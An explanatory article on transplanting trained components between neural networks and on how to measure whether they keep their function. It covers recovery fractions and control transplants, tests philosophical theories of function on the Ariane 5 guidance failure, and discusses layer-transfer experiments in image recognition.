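# Reusing learned components in other models, and whether they keep their function

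## Parts of a neural network and how a transplant is tested

In machine learning, component reuse means taking part of one trained model and putting it into another. The part may be a layer, several neighbouring layers, a table of numbers, the change that extra training made to a model, or a written skill that a software agent has worked out. Engineers do this because training is expensive, and if a part already detects edges in images or works through equations, another model may not have to learn the same thing. It is hard to tell whether the part still does its old work in the new model, because the new model can improve for reasons that have little to do with what the part used to do.

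A component here is any such separable part. The donor is the model the component comes from, the recipient is the model it goes into, and the hybrid is the recipient with the component in place.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image or a text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, applies a simple step such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. The activations change with every input, but the weights stay the same.

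Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a formula called the loss scores how wrong the output is, and an algorithm works backwards through the layers to find which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss. Every weight then moves a little in that direction, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specific set of examples. Engineers can also freeze some weights, which means training leaves them unchanged.

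Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token's position. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each containing attention weights and feed-forward weights, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attention weights mostly route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward weights often transform features or retrieve facts. Attention weights compute how relevant each position is to every other, then mix information in those proportions. Feed-forward weights work on each position separately. They expand its list into a much longer one, apply a non-linear step and shrink it back.

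Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each adds to it:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

At any depth, the list equals the original token's numbers plus everything the earlier blocks have added. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer adds something that cancels it.

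This additive design makes transformers look easy to take apart. Removing a block takes two terms out of the sum, and the computation still runs if a block of the same size is inserted from elsewhere.

### Why a part depends on its neighbours

A transplanted layer can run in its new network and still give poor results. During training, a middle layer receives only the activations produced by the earlier layers of its own network, and learns to process those. The corrections it receives come back through the later layers, so it learns to produce output that those layers can use.

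If one layer writes to the running sum through a matrix W and a later layer reads from it through a matrix V, the signal from the first to the second passes through the product VW, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Suppose a copy of the whole network has its internal coordinates rotated by Q. Its writing matrix is QW and its reading matrix is VQᵀ, where Qᵀ undoes the rotation. The product is VQᵀQW = VW, so the copy behaves exactly as the original does. But replacing only the original's reading layer with the copy's changes the product to VQᵀW, which garbles the signal even though both networks worked correctly and computed the same thing.

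By default, networks that start from different random weights share no common ordering of neurons, so the fortieth neuron in one has no particular relation to the fortieth in the other (Truong and Phan, 2026, *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*). Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same ordering, so copying a component between them without adjustment is much more likely to work.

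Models built from the same pretrained network can still perform differently, though. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared models that judge whether two passages have the same author. The models used the same pretrained network of 149 million weights, scholarly texts and training loss, but differed in the final scoring step. One averaged the activations over all tokens before comparing passages, while another compared the passages token by token. The averaging model placed 12.1 per cent of the right passages in its top twenty, and the token-by-token model placed 48.5 per cent. Simple features of style, such as word length and punctuation, were about equally readable at every layer of both models.

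The models differed in where they used this information. When the researchers fed in a wrong passage and then restored the right passage's activations one layer at a time, the averaging model seemed to have gathered the authorship signal by its early to middle layers, and the token-by-token model only in later ones. They attribute this to the training corrections, which averaging spreads evenly over all tokens and token-by-token matching sends only to the tokens that win a match. The tests used only 148 sets of passages, and they write only that the scorer "appears to determine" the location. Still, the results are fair evidence that what a layer does depends partly on what comes after it.

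### Five kinds of move

Researchers move components in several ways, and these differ mainly in how much learning follows.

- Reuse with retraining starts the new model from the donor's weights and lets further training change them along with everything else.
- In frozen reuse the component keeps its weights, and only the parts around it learn.
- A connector is a small trained layer between two networks that translates the output of one into the form the other expects. (Papers also say stitch layer or projection.) If f is the front of the donor, g the back of the recipient and T the connector, the hybrid computes g(T(f(x))). *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) sets out the balance to strike: T must be flexible enough to translate, without giving the hybrid more capacity than the two joined pieces have.
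- Direct copying overwrites some of the recipient's weights with the donor's and trains nothing. *Beyond Learning* (2026), which copies single weight matrices, treats two of them as compatible if their names and shapes match. That is enough for the calculation to run, and the rotation example shows how little else it guarantees.
- Adding a weight difference starts from one model before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones leaves a task vector, which engineers then add to the weights of another model. The method assumes that a given place in the table of weights plays a similar part in both.

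### The recovery fraction

To say how much of a donor's ability arrived, a raw score is not enough. A hybrid that scores 70 per cent is a triumph if the recipient scored 40 and a failure if it scored 75. The recovery fraction puts the hybrid on a scale between the two original models:

R = (hybrid score − recipient score) / (donor score − recipient score)

If, for example, the recipient answers 40 per cent of a test correctly, the donor 80 and the hybrid 70, then R = (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the hybrid has closed three quarters of the gap. An R of 0 means the transplant did not change the recipient's score, and 1 means the hybrid scores the same as the donor. R can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

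If the hybrid still scores 70 and the recipient scores 69 and the donor 71, R is 0.5, but this value means almost nothing. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 3.2 points. That produces an uncertainty in R of 0.08 with the earlier gap of 40 points between recipient and donor, but 1.6 with a gap of 2 points, so the same experiment could easily have given an R of −1.1 or 2.1. The recipient's and donor's scores also have errors, and an error of a few points in them can reverse the sign of the denominator.

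Kulumba and colleagues had this problem with the same formula, which they used when restoring activations inside one model. When the denominator was near zero, tiny changes in score produced enormous percentages. For their main results, they therefore used a yes-or-no measure of whether the model still ranked the right passage above the wrong one after the intervention.

In real transplants, the measure sometimes works and sometimes fails. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied whole layers between models of matching design without any further training. In one test, the donor was a medical version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, and the recipient was the general-purpose model it was trained from. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the recipient scored 63.16 per cent, the donor 72.98, and the hybrid, which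 had six of the donor's 32 layers, 69.60, so R is about 0.66. The confidence interval for the hybrid's gain over the recipient ran from 3.69 to 9.19 percentage points. Even if the gap between donor and recipient is treated as exact, R could lie between 0.38 and 0.94.

The same researchers also moved layers from reasoning-trained models into general-purpose ones, in six matched sets, and tested the hybrids on 413 mathematics problems not used to choose the layers. In two sets the donor did worse than the recipient, which makes R misleading. One of those hybrids improved on its recipient but has a negative R. The other scored a point below its recipient but has a positive R, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. R should therefore be reported with the raw scores of the donor, recipient and hybrid.

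### Control transplants

Even if R is high and the gap is wide, the hybrid may have improved because of the transplant operation itself. A control transplant checks for this by repeating the operation without whatever is thought to cause the improvement.

One control is to insert an untrained component with the same shape but random weights. If the hybrid does just as well as it did with the trained component, the benefit didn't come from what the donor had learned. Another control is to put the recipient's own component through the same procedure. With direct copying this should change nothing, so it mainly catches software errors. When a connector is used, it measures the damage done by the join itself, which is why vision researchers join a network to itself. Truong and Phan add that a sham intervention should disturb the recipient about as strongly as the real one, because a network may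 react to any large disturbance.

Lee and colleagues chose each span of layers by finding where reasoning training had most changed the pattern of similarities among a model's activations. To test whether position mattered, they also copied equally wide spans from other depths of the same donors. On average, the chosen spans raised accuracy by 3.2 points on a set of 87 mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of a harder competition. Spans that did not overlap the chosen ones lowered accuracy. Hybrids with the chosen spans still solved 91.9 per cent of the problems the recipient could already solve, compared with 82.2 per cent for hybrids with spans from elsewhere. This is good evidence that the gain depends on which donor layers are copied, although in several models the margin over other positions was within the noise.

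The hybrids wrote longer solutions, which can help by itself, so the researchers also tested the effect of length. They made five of the recipient models, without transplants, keep writing by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model stopped early. On the 87 problems, this worked better than the transplant in two models and worse in the other three. Extra length probably accounts for some of the gain in some models.

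In the reverse exchange, the general-purpose model's six layers replaced those of the medical model, whose score moved from 72.98 to 73.84, a change within the margin of error. The medical model's layers could carry medical competence to another model, yet the medical model performed about as well without them. A successful transplant therefore does not show that the donor's ability is located in the transplanted layers.

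### Training after the move

Further training makes it harder to tell whether a component has kept its function, because a rise in the hybrid's score may come from the component, from the new examples, or from the rest of the network learning to work around the component. Readers can rarely tell from a method's name whether the hybrid was trained further. In *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026), "direct replacement" means that donor layers replace the recipient's and are then trained together with one neighbouring layer on each side. With three donor layers in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, this training changes about 28.5 per cent of the weights.

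Training only the connector while everything else stays frozen is a milder case, but it still makes the result harder to interpret. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) defines the aim as finding out whether the receiving half can do its job on the other network's activations. A connector trained on task performance can score well in other ways. *Model Stitching* (2023) suggests that it may give the receiving half a generic, unrealistic set of strong features that happen to produce the right label. According to *Model Alignment Search* (2025), it can also use directions in the donor's activations that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) describes methods that train the connectors with the rest of the network unfrozen, so the joined halves are no longer guaranteed to be the original ones.

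The remedy is to train a control hybrid on the same examples for the same number of steps, and count only the difference between the two hybrids' results.

### Detecting, moving and lasting

Truong and Phan separate three claims about a donor's signature that are easy to confuse. The signature is detectable if some measurement can recognise it, transplantable if it is still present after a transfer into another network, and causally persistent if it keeps shaping the recipient as the recipient trains further. A signature can have one of these properties without having the next.

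Their own experiment tests only detection. They trained five small networks on images of handwritten digits, each from a different random start, and rotated each donor's coordinates to fit each recipient's. They then fed the recipient's activations into the donor's final layer and recorded its output for each class. From those patterns they identified the right donor in all 20 pairings. The p-value was 1/120, the smallest possible with five donors. They did not move any components into a recipient or resume training, so the experiment does not test the other two claims.

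The layer copying by Lee and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether components keep their function when moved. In five of the six sets, hybrids with the chosen layers predicted and wrote text more like the donor's than hybrids with layers from elsewhere did, but they still fell well short of matching the donor. In the sixth set, the transplant raised the score on one competition by 7.5 points but left the hybrid less like its donor than the control transplants did. Three of the hybrids also made gains on problems that neither parent model had solved. Lee and colleagues did not train the hybrids after copying the layers, so the results don't show whether the layers would keep their function through later training.

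A component can therefore raise a score without doing in the recipient what it did in the donor. Whether it has then kept its function depends on what "function" means. The word can refer to what a part does in its current system, or to what the part is for, which is the effect that led a designer or a process of selection to put it there.

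## Philosophical accounts of function, tested on a reused rocket guidance unit

When engineers move a part to a new machine, what the part does can differ from what it is for. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight because a guidance unit reused from Ariane 4 was still running a routine that the new rocket did not need. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the accident in enough detail to test the main philosophical definitions of function on it.

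### How the routine brought down flight 501

An inertial reference unit uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to measure a rocket's orientation and motion. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer, while the other ran at the same time as a backup. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

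Before launch, an alignment routine in the unit uses gravity to find the vertical and the Earth's rotation to find north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, and a full alignment takes 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 4 the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown, and four seconds later other systems began steps that took hours to undo. If the launch team halted the countdown between those two moments, a new alignment could make them miss the launch window. The engineers therefore let the routine run for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. The team used this feature once, in 1989. In a countdown without such a halt, the routine kept running into the flight, where its results were meaningless.

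Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the quick restart. Its engineers kept the feature anyway, "for commonality reasons", and the board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The routine was therefore set to run for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

1. The routine kept calculating a value called horizontal bias, a check on the precision of the alignment that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4 did, so the value grew much larger than the engineers expected.
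2. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value passed the limit, and the conversion produced an error in the spare unit.
3. The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The spare stopped, and the active unit, which was running the same software on the same motion, stopped about 0.05 seconds later.
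4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern in place of measurements, and the main computer processed the pattern as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees against the airflow, the boosters separated from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error of this type and protected the conversions of four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They judged that these values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. Horizontal bias could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's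 trajectory out of the unit's specification. After the accident, simulations with that trajectory reproduced the failure.

Very little on flight 501 malfunctioned in the usual sense. The gyroscopes worked, and the guidance unit shut down as specified. Whether the alignment routine kept its function, lost it or failed to perform it depends on how function is defined.

### Causal roles

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from how scientists explain what a complicated system can do, which is by breaking that capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts and showing how they combine. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine can complete one task and the tasks follow in a set order. On his definition, a component has the function of doing F in a system when it can do F there and a good explanation of something the system can do relies partly on that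 fact. This is the component's causal role. The heart's function is to pump, because its pumping explains how the body moves oxygen and food around. The heart also makes a noise, but explanations of circulation do not rely on it.

On Cummins's account, how the component came to be there makes no difference to its function. He uses the example of the contractile vacuole, a small organ that pumps excess water out of single-celled freshwater animals. Some marine species have it too, though they have no excess water to remove. He suggests that if someone successfully moved the freshwater species into salt water, we would probably say the organ had lost its function, because the animal would no longer be getting rid of excess water. By contrast, he argues that if flying stopped being useful to pigeons, their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, because they would still explain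 how the pigeons fly.

The 50-second feature on Ariane 5 resembles the vacuole in salt water. On Ariane 4, it helped the launch team restart a countdown quickly. The Ariane 5 team had no such procedure, so the feature had lost that causal role before the rocket left the ground. The same routine still aligned the unit before launch, and the gyroscopes still measured rotation. Some parts of a reused unit can therefore keep their causal roles while others lose them, so a claim that "the component kept its function" has to name the part and the capacity.

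The definition is broad, though. It gives the overflowing conversion a central role in explaining how Ariane 5 destroyed itself, even though the conversion has no role in explaining how the rocket steers. Cummins tries to limit this problem by ranking explanations. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts need a lot of organisation to produce the system's capacity. These criteria are enough to exclude the heart's noise, but an analysis of the events on flight 501 does well on all of them. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to choose which capacity to explain, and accident investigators and rocket designers will choose differently. A transplanted layer can likewise have one causal role in a hybrid's correct answers and another in its mistakes.

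*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) makes a different objection. If a component must be able to do F to have the function F, nothing can fail at its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump would not have the function of pumping, yet doctors call it diseased because pumping is what it is for. Assigning functions by similarity to working examples does not solve the problem, since driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being a defective one. Cummins had already conceded in a footnote that people say things like "its function is to prevent accidents, though it can't" when they mean what the designer intended. But he held that the sciences he was discussing do not need this way of speaking, because brains and societies have no designers to consult. *Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander, 2017) disputes this, arguing that physiologists rely on a notion of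 normal function when they explain how bodies operate, so malfunction cannot be explained by designers' intentions alone.

The causal-role account remains the easiest to use in experiments on models, because researchers can remove or replace a component and measure what changes. But when a layer stops working, they can use this account only to show that the layer no longer contributes. To call the layer broken, they also have to say what it was supposed to do.

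### Selected functions

According to Larry Wright's article *Functions* (1973), X has the function Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits the article with changing the direction of the debate and reads much of the later literature as refining its idea.

This account needed refining, as an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed in 1976. A scientist notices a leaking gas hose but passes out from the gas before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of the leak, but nobody would call this the leak's function.

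Millikan rules out the hose by requiring a history of copying or production. Roughly, a component has F as its proper function (her term for selected function) if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and exists partly because they did. It also has that function if it was produced by something whose own function is to get F done, and which normally does so by making items like this one. A can opener built on a completely new principle has no ancestors, but its maker's purpose gives it a function, even if it never opens a can. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gives the biological version, in which a trait's function is whatever it did in an organism's ancestors that caused natural selection to favour the genes for it.

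On this account, the 50-second feature on Ariane 5 still had the function of allowing a quick restart, even though no Ariane 5 countdown could use it. Engineers had introduced it for that purpose on earlier Ariane rockets, and the Ariane 5 software was descended from theirs. But the last step in this history is weak, because Ariane 5's engineers seem to have kept the software because it worked as a whole, and kept the feature only as part of it. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a property from selection *of* whatever accompanies it. A sieve that lets only small balls through selects for small size, and if all the small balls are green, there is also selection of green balls. In the same way, the Ariane 5 engineers selected for a working guidance unit, which involved selection of the restart feature.

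Millikan's treatment of normal conditions fits the accident even better. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but its failure to do so under water or without oxygen is not a defect. She argues that the conditions that matter are roughly those in which the behaviour helped the mouse's ancestors survive. For the alignment software, those conditions included Ariane 4's trajectory, on which the value of horizontal bias stayed small. Ariane 5 ran the same software outside its normal conditions. Similarly, a transplanted layer's normal conditions are the activations that its original network produced during training, and the recipient may never produce anything like them.

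The best-known objection to all historical accounts is Swampman, from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson (1987). In Millikan's version, scattered molecules happen to form an exact double of you. The double's heart pumps as yours does, but it has no function because it has no history, which strikes many people as absurd. Millikan accepts this result. She means her definition as a theory of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, so the double's heart can resemble yours without having a function, just as fool's gold passes every casual test for gold. She adds that nothing as complex as a living body has ever actually appeared without the right history. The objection has little force against model transplants, since a copied layer does have a history. It would apply to random weights that happened to match a trained layer exactly.

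Outdated functions cause more trouble in practice. If an organ did something useful for distant ancestors but has done nothing since, a definition that counts all of history still assigns it the old function. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) instead defines a trait's functions as the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. By that definition, the restart feature had probably lost its function on Ariane 5, because its usefulness for restarts no longer explained why it was there. The definition leaves it somewhat vague what counts as recent. Peter Schwartz raised a deeper problem in 1999. If every member of a species has had the same trait for a long time, selection has had no alternatives to eliminate, so no recent selection has given the trait a function. He proposed counting continuing usefulness instead.

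### Designers, users and self-maintaining systems

A rocket part's function seems to depend on what its engineers designed it to do, rather than on natural history. Cummins allows that both design and regular use can give a thing a function. He imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time is the stone's function, although nobody put it there to do that.

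The main objection to basing function on intentions is that they are too easy to have. Someone can sincerely intend a lucky coin to prevent accidents, for example. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas respond in *Technical Functions* (2010) with the idea of a use plan, a series of actions by which a user can reach a goal with the help of an object. Someone who ascribes a function to the object must believe that it has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of this capacity, and must be able to justify both beliefs. The people who developed the plan must also have chosen the object for that capacity and passed the plan on to users. The lucky coin does not have the function of preventing accidents because the belief that it can do so is unjustified. The restart feature met all these conditions on Ariane 4, where the launch team had a procedure that used it. Ariane 5 had no such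 procedure, so on this account the feature had no function there.

Beth Preston reaches a different result. In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) she accepts both causal roles and proper functions, which depend on history. An artefact gets a proper function when people make further copies because earlier ones did something useful. The inventor's intention is not enough to give it one, so the first example of a new device has only a causal role. Vermaas and Houkes objected that this denies a proper function to every prototype, including prototypes that plainly fail at what they are for. Preston accepted this consequence, because she thinks a purpose that exists only in somebody's plans is not yet an established function. Many model transplants are prototypes in this sense, tried once by one research group. On her view, the transplanted component has its old function and a new causal role,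 and it would acquire a new proper function only if people went on copying it for what it now does.

The organisational account defines function without referring to distant ancestors or designers. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno assign a function to a part when it helps to maintain an organised system that produces and maintains the part. A heart qualifies because it keeps the body alive and the body keeps the heart alive. The system must also have different parts that contribute in different ways, which excludes a candle flame. Reproductive organs are a difficult case because they do little to maintain the individual that has them. The three philosophers replied in 2011 that the organisation can extend across parent and offspring.

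A rocket does not build or repair its guidance unit, and a language model's calculations do not produce or repair its weights, so neither has parts with functions of this kind. A company that trains a model, sells access to it and uses the proceeds to pay for the next round of training comes closer to the definition, but the self-maintaining system is then the company rather than the model.

### Co-option

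A component that has lost its old use may gain another. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba gave biologists a word for this in *Exaptation* (1982). They define an adaptation as a feature that natural selection shaped for its current use. An exaptation is a feature that is useful now but that selection shaped for something else, or did not shape for any use. Co-option is the process by which a feature acquires its new use.

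Gould and Vrba's best-known example is feathers. On the account they followed, feathers first evolved because they kept small dinosaurs or early birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms may then have helped to catch insects, and animals used them to fly only later. The feathers did not have to change when they were co-opted. Selection then favoured feathers that were better for flight, and the flight feathers of modern birds have stiff, lopsided vanes that would not help keep a bird warm. Gould and Vrba call these later changes secondary adaptations.

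Millikan, in a later essay, classes exaptations as a kind of causal-role function, the type that Cummins defined. A feather that has only just become useful for flight has a causal role in flying, while its selected function is still keeping the bird warm. Flying also becomes a selected function once the feather's contribution to flight has helped to explain why later birds have it. This change has no sharp boundary, and the feather can keep both functions.

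The restart feature was not co-opted on Ariane 5, because it gained no new use. The main computer did treat the unit's diagnostic pattern as flight data, but a new effect counts as co-option only if it is useful to the system. Likewise, a transplanted component that changes the recipient model's output has new effects, but researchers need evidence that it benefits the recipient more than a control transplant does before they can call this co-option.

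### Whether gradient training is selection

The order of events for feathers applies to neural networks only if training is a process of selection, and training does not look much like one. In natural selection, variants compete, and those that do better survive and leave more offspring. Gradient training calculates which way to move each weight and moves it that way, without any weights competing, reproducing or dying.

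Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) removes part of the difficulty. He defines a component's function as the activity that led to it being copied or retained more than others in the same population. He developed the idea for the brain, where young nerve cells form too many connections and experience determines which survive. A surviving connection has a function even though it never reproduces. One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet helping them last does not seem to be the function of hardness. Garson answers that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense, because one rock's survival does not affect another's chances.

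The mathematics of a single training step helps to show whether features in a network meet this condition. Suppose that a network's output is a weighted sum of features:

y = a₁f₁(x) + a₂f₂(x) + … + aₙfₙ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i responds to the input x, and aᵢ is the weight that connects it to the output. For a loss L and a step size η, gradient training changes each weight by

Δaᵢ = −η · (∂L/∂y) · fᵢ(x)

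The factor ∂L/∂y is how fast the loss changes as the output rises. If the output is too low, this factor is negative, and training increases the weight of every feature that responds positively to that input. Over many examples, features that respond when the output should be higher gain influence because of their effect on the output, which is close to Wright's "there because it does Z".

The features also affect one another, because the same factor scales all their corrections and shrinks towards zero as the output becomes correct. If one feature removes most of the error early on, slower features receive only small corrections. In Garson's terms, that makes the features of one network more like competing nerve connections than rocks on a beach. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a connection lasts only if further corrections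 keep restoring it. Under weight decay, a connection that is still strong late in training has probably been useful recently, which is the sort of history that Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version requires.

Several researchers have drawn the comparison. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) argues that gradient steps select features by strengthening the paths that lead through them. Once a feature is strong enough, its random combinations with other features, previously only noise, become candidates for the next round. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies the random initial weights as the source of variation. Gradient descent then amplifies the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. The paper qualifies the comparison because this selection is strong and highly directed.

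Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) is relevant to how much the directedness matters. Arthur defines a broader process, cumulative selection, that needs neither a population nor reproduction, and he includes neural networks among his examples. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it. Changes that make the system more stable tend to stay, because less stable states soon change again.

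He illustrates this with Neander's lottery, in which a player tries to match seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Redrawing all seven every time takes 30⁷ attempts on average, about 22 billion. A player who can alter a ticket needs only one. Keeping each correct number and redrawing the rest takes about 76 attempts on average by Arthur's approximation, or 204 if the numbers have to come right in a fixed order.

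The lottery also bears on an old objection from Cummins, who argued that selection cannot explain why an organism has the organs it has, because selection only removes bad genetic plans and cannot alter a plan. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replied that this misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions. In the lottery, keeping the early successes makes the complete match vastly more likely, so those successes help explain what appears later. Training builds on its earlier results in the same way.

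Gradient training still fits Arthur's first condition poorly, because its changes are far from random. The initial weights are random, and usually so is the choice of examples for each step, but the loss determines the step's direction. This matters to a biologist who wants to explain how complex design can arise without foresight, because that explanation needs variation that is blind to its results. For assigning functions, though, it is reasonable to count training as selection. That task requires only a link from a component's past effects to its present existence, and gradient training supplies this link more directly than natural selection does.

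Training, however, strengthens and weakens connections within layers but does not usually keep or discard whole layers, so a layer's selected function is at best the combined function of its features. Some of those features may be by-products, like the green balls in the sieve. Training selects for lower loss on the training examples, which may differ from what the engineers intended. If nearly every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass, training may strengthen a feature that responds to grass because the feature helps to identify cows. Its selected function is then to detect grass.

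Readers who still reject the comparison can use Millikan's provision for products. A training program is an artefact that people use to produce networks with low loss, so the networks inherit a function from the program's purpose. This argument applies more easily to the whole network than to any layer inside it.

### What each account predicts for a moved component

Suppose a layer helped its donor model recognise animals, and engineers copy it into a recipient model that reads medical scans. The accounts differ on what function the layer has just after the move, and on what function it has if the hybrid then trains on scans and the layer proves useful.

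| Account | Just after the move | After training in which the layer helps to read scans |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role (Cummins) | Kept if the layer still helps the hybrid to recognise animals, otherwise lost | Replaced by whatever the layer now contributes |
| Selected function, all history counted (Millikan, Neander) | Kept, even if the layer can no longer perform it | Old function kept and a new one added |
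| Selected function, recent history only (Godfrey-Smith, 1994) | Kept for a while | Replaced, once the old effect no longer explains why the weights last |
| Use plans (Houkes and Vermaas) | Replaced, if the engineers have good reason to expect the layer to help with scans | Unchanged until people adopt another plan |
| Organisational (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno) | None before or after the move | None |

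A frozen layer is the hardest case for the historical accounts. Training cannot change the layer's weights, so it cannot select anything inside the layer, but it can still strengthen the connections from the layer to the rest of the hybrid. On Garson's definition, those connections acquire the new function and the layer has only been co-opted. Engineers can also select a layer. If they try twenty layers in the recipient and keep the one that works best for reading scans, that layer is there because it helps the hybrid read scans, even though its weights have not changed.

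The accounts also require different evidence. To identify a layer's causal role, researchers remove it from the hybrid, or replace it with an untrained one, and compare the results on animals and on scans. To identify its selected function, they need a record of training that shows which examples the donor learned from, which features grew because of them, and whether later training kept or overwrote those features. A high recovery fraction is evidence only about causal role. It could occur whether the layer still does its old work or its old features happen to suit the new task.

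Replacement is the hardest result to establish because it requires testing the layer at least twice. Immediately after the move, the layer should still respond to animals as it did in the donor. After further training, it should have changed in ways that help the hybrid read scans, and restoring the donor's original weights should make the hybrid worse at reading them. If the original weights work just as well, the layer has gained a new use without being reshaped for it, as feathers did when animals first used them to fly.

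## Image-recognition layers reused for new images

Some of the first careful measurements of layers moved between networks come from image recognition. Most of the early image-recognition networks were convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how closely each patch matches them. After training on photographs, the filters in the first layer nearly always respond to edges at particular angles (Gabor filters) or to blobs of colour, whatever the network's task. The last layer gives a score to each class in the training set, such as tabby cat or volcano, so it is specific to that set. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) investigated how far into a network the layers remain general.

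### Splitting ImageNet in half

The researchers randomly divided the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, into two halves, A and B. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. These original networks named the right class for 62.5 per cent of new images.

To test the first three layers, for example, the researchers copied them from the network trained on A, froze them, added five layers with random weights on top, and trained those five on B. They did this for every number of copied layers from one to seven. In a control, the frozen layers came from B's own network, so their task stayed the same and only the layers above them were retrained from random weights. The researchers used four random splits, but each network took nine and a half days to train, so they had few results at each depth.

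| Layers copied and frozen | Control (B's layers, trained again on B) | Transfer (A's layers, trained on B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss, mostly also present in the control |
| 6 or 7 | Accuracy nearly back to the original | Clear loss, about 8 points by layer 7, mostly absent from the control |

### Neighbours that trained together

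The control makes it possible to split the loss in accuracy into two parts:

original − transfer = (original − control) + (control − transfer)

Copying layers hurt performance both by separating them from the layers that used to sit above them and by reusing features that suit the original images (A) better than the new ones (B). The separation did more damage in layers 3 to 5, and the poorly suited features did more in layers 6 and 7.

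The control lost accuracy even though putting back the original upper layers would have restored it to 62.5 per cent. Training from new random weights did not reproduce those layers or produce any others that worked as well. The lower and upper layers had originally adjusted to each other, but with the lower layers frozen, only the upper layers could change. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. When they let the copied layers learn too, the control returned to about its original accuracy.

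Most of the fourth layer's performance loss on B also occurs when the task stays the same. Without this control, the loss would probably be taken as evidence that the layer's features were specific to A. The layer still turns the same images into the same activations, but the new layers above it cannot make full use of them. Joining the front of one trained network to the back of another causes a similar problem. The subtraction assumes that separating the layers does equal damage in the control and the transfer, which is reasonable when A and B are random halves of one collection.

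The random halves were also very similar, with six or seven members of the cat family in each. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of mostly man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. By layer 7, accuracy had dropped by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves. Features transferred between these dissimilar halves still worked better than random filters, which reduced accuracy almost to chance once three or more layers were random. However, one of the networks with random filters never learned its own training images, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

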